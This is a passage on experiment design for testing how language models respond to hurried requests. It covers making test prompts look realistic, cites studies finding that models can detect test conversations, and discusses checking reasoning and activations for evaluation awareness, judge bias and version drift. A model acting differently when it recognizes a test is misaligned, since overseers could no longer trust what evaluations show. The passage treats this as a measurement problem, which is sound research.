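The test items should read like ordinary messages, because a model may recognize that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models scored 0.76 to 0.89 at distinguishing test conversations from real ones, where guessing would score 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists multiple-choice options and stiff, formal phrasing among the signs that can give a test away.

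If models recognize that they are being tested, the results would be most distorted if this happened more in one condition than another. A remark about a neighbor's train may look like a trick question, while a request from a hurried owner may seem real. Li and colleagues provide 20 questions for checking this, including one about whether the person asking already seems to know what a good reply would look like. A researcher could ask each model several of these questions about the prompts in every condition. If the model rates the bystander prompts as much more test-like than the hurried ones, the bystander sentences need rewriting.

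The model's written reasoning can also be checked for signs that it recognized a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) flagged reasoning that treated the task as an evaluation and repeated the main analysis without it. For 11 of the 15 models, fewer than 5% of replies were flagged in any condition. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. For all six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activations.

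An AI judge that sees a frantic request might label a short reply as a commitment, or excuse a guess because the user had no time, so the judge should see the request without the added sentence. The tone of the reply could still cause errors. To check for this, people who don't know which condition each reply came from should label a few hundred replies per condition, and the researcher should use those labels to compare the judge's error rates between conditions.

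If a model answers nearly every incomplete request, a pilot can identify requests that it answers only 30% to 80% of the time with a neutral sentence. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) uses another method for scores near a ceiling. Applied here, it would take only the incomplete requests where the model asked or declined with the neutral sentence, and count those where it switches to answering. If there were 120 such requests, and 24 switched only with the hurried user and 6 only with the bystander, the difference would be (24 − 6)/120, or 15 percentage points. The bystander comparison is needed because some replies would change on a second attempt anyway.

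An added sentence may change the task. An owner with a train to catch might want a simpler script, so a simpler script could be the right answer rather than a sign of haste. People who don't know the purpose of the study should read each prompt and judge whether the added sentence calls for a shorter reply, discourages questions or changes what a correct script would be.

The permission to decline must also be worded identically in every condition, because its wording can affect how often a model abstains. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 abstained on more than 50% of medical questions with no correct option when it could firmly reject the options. When it had to say "I don't know" instead, it abstained on only 25%.

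Finally, a company may replace or update a model during the study. Lin cites substantial changes in GPT-4's performance on several tasks between March and June 2023. If a researcher ran the neutral prompts one week and the hurried prompts the next, the effect of an update in between could be mistaken for an effect of hurry. Running the prompts from all conditions in random order prevents this. The researcher should also record the exact model version and date, save every prompt and raw reply, and include at least one open-weight model so that others can repeat the experiment on the same weights.
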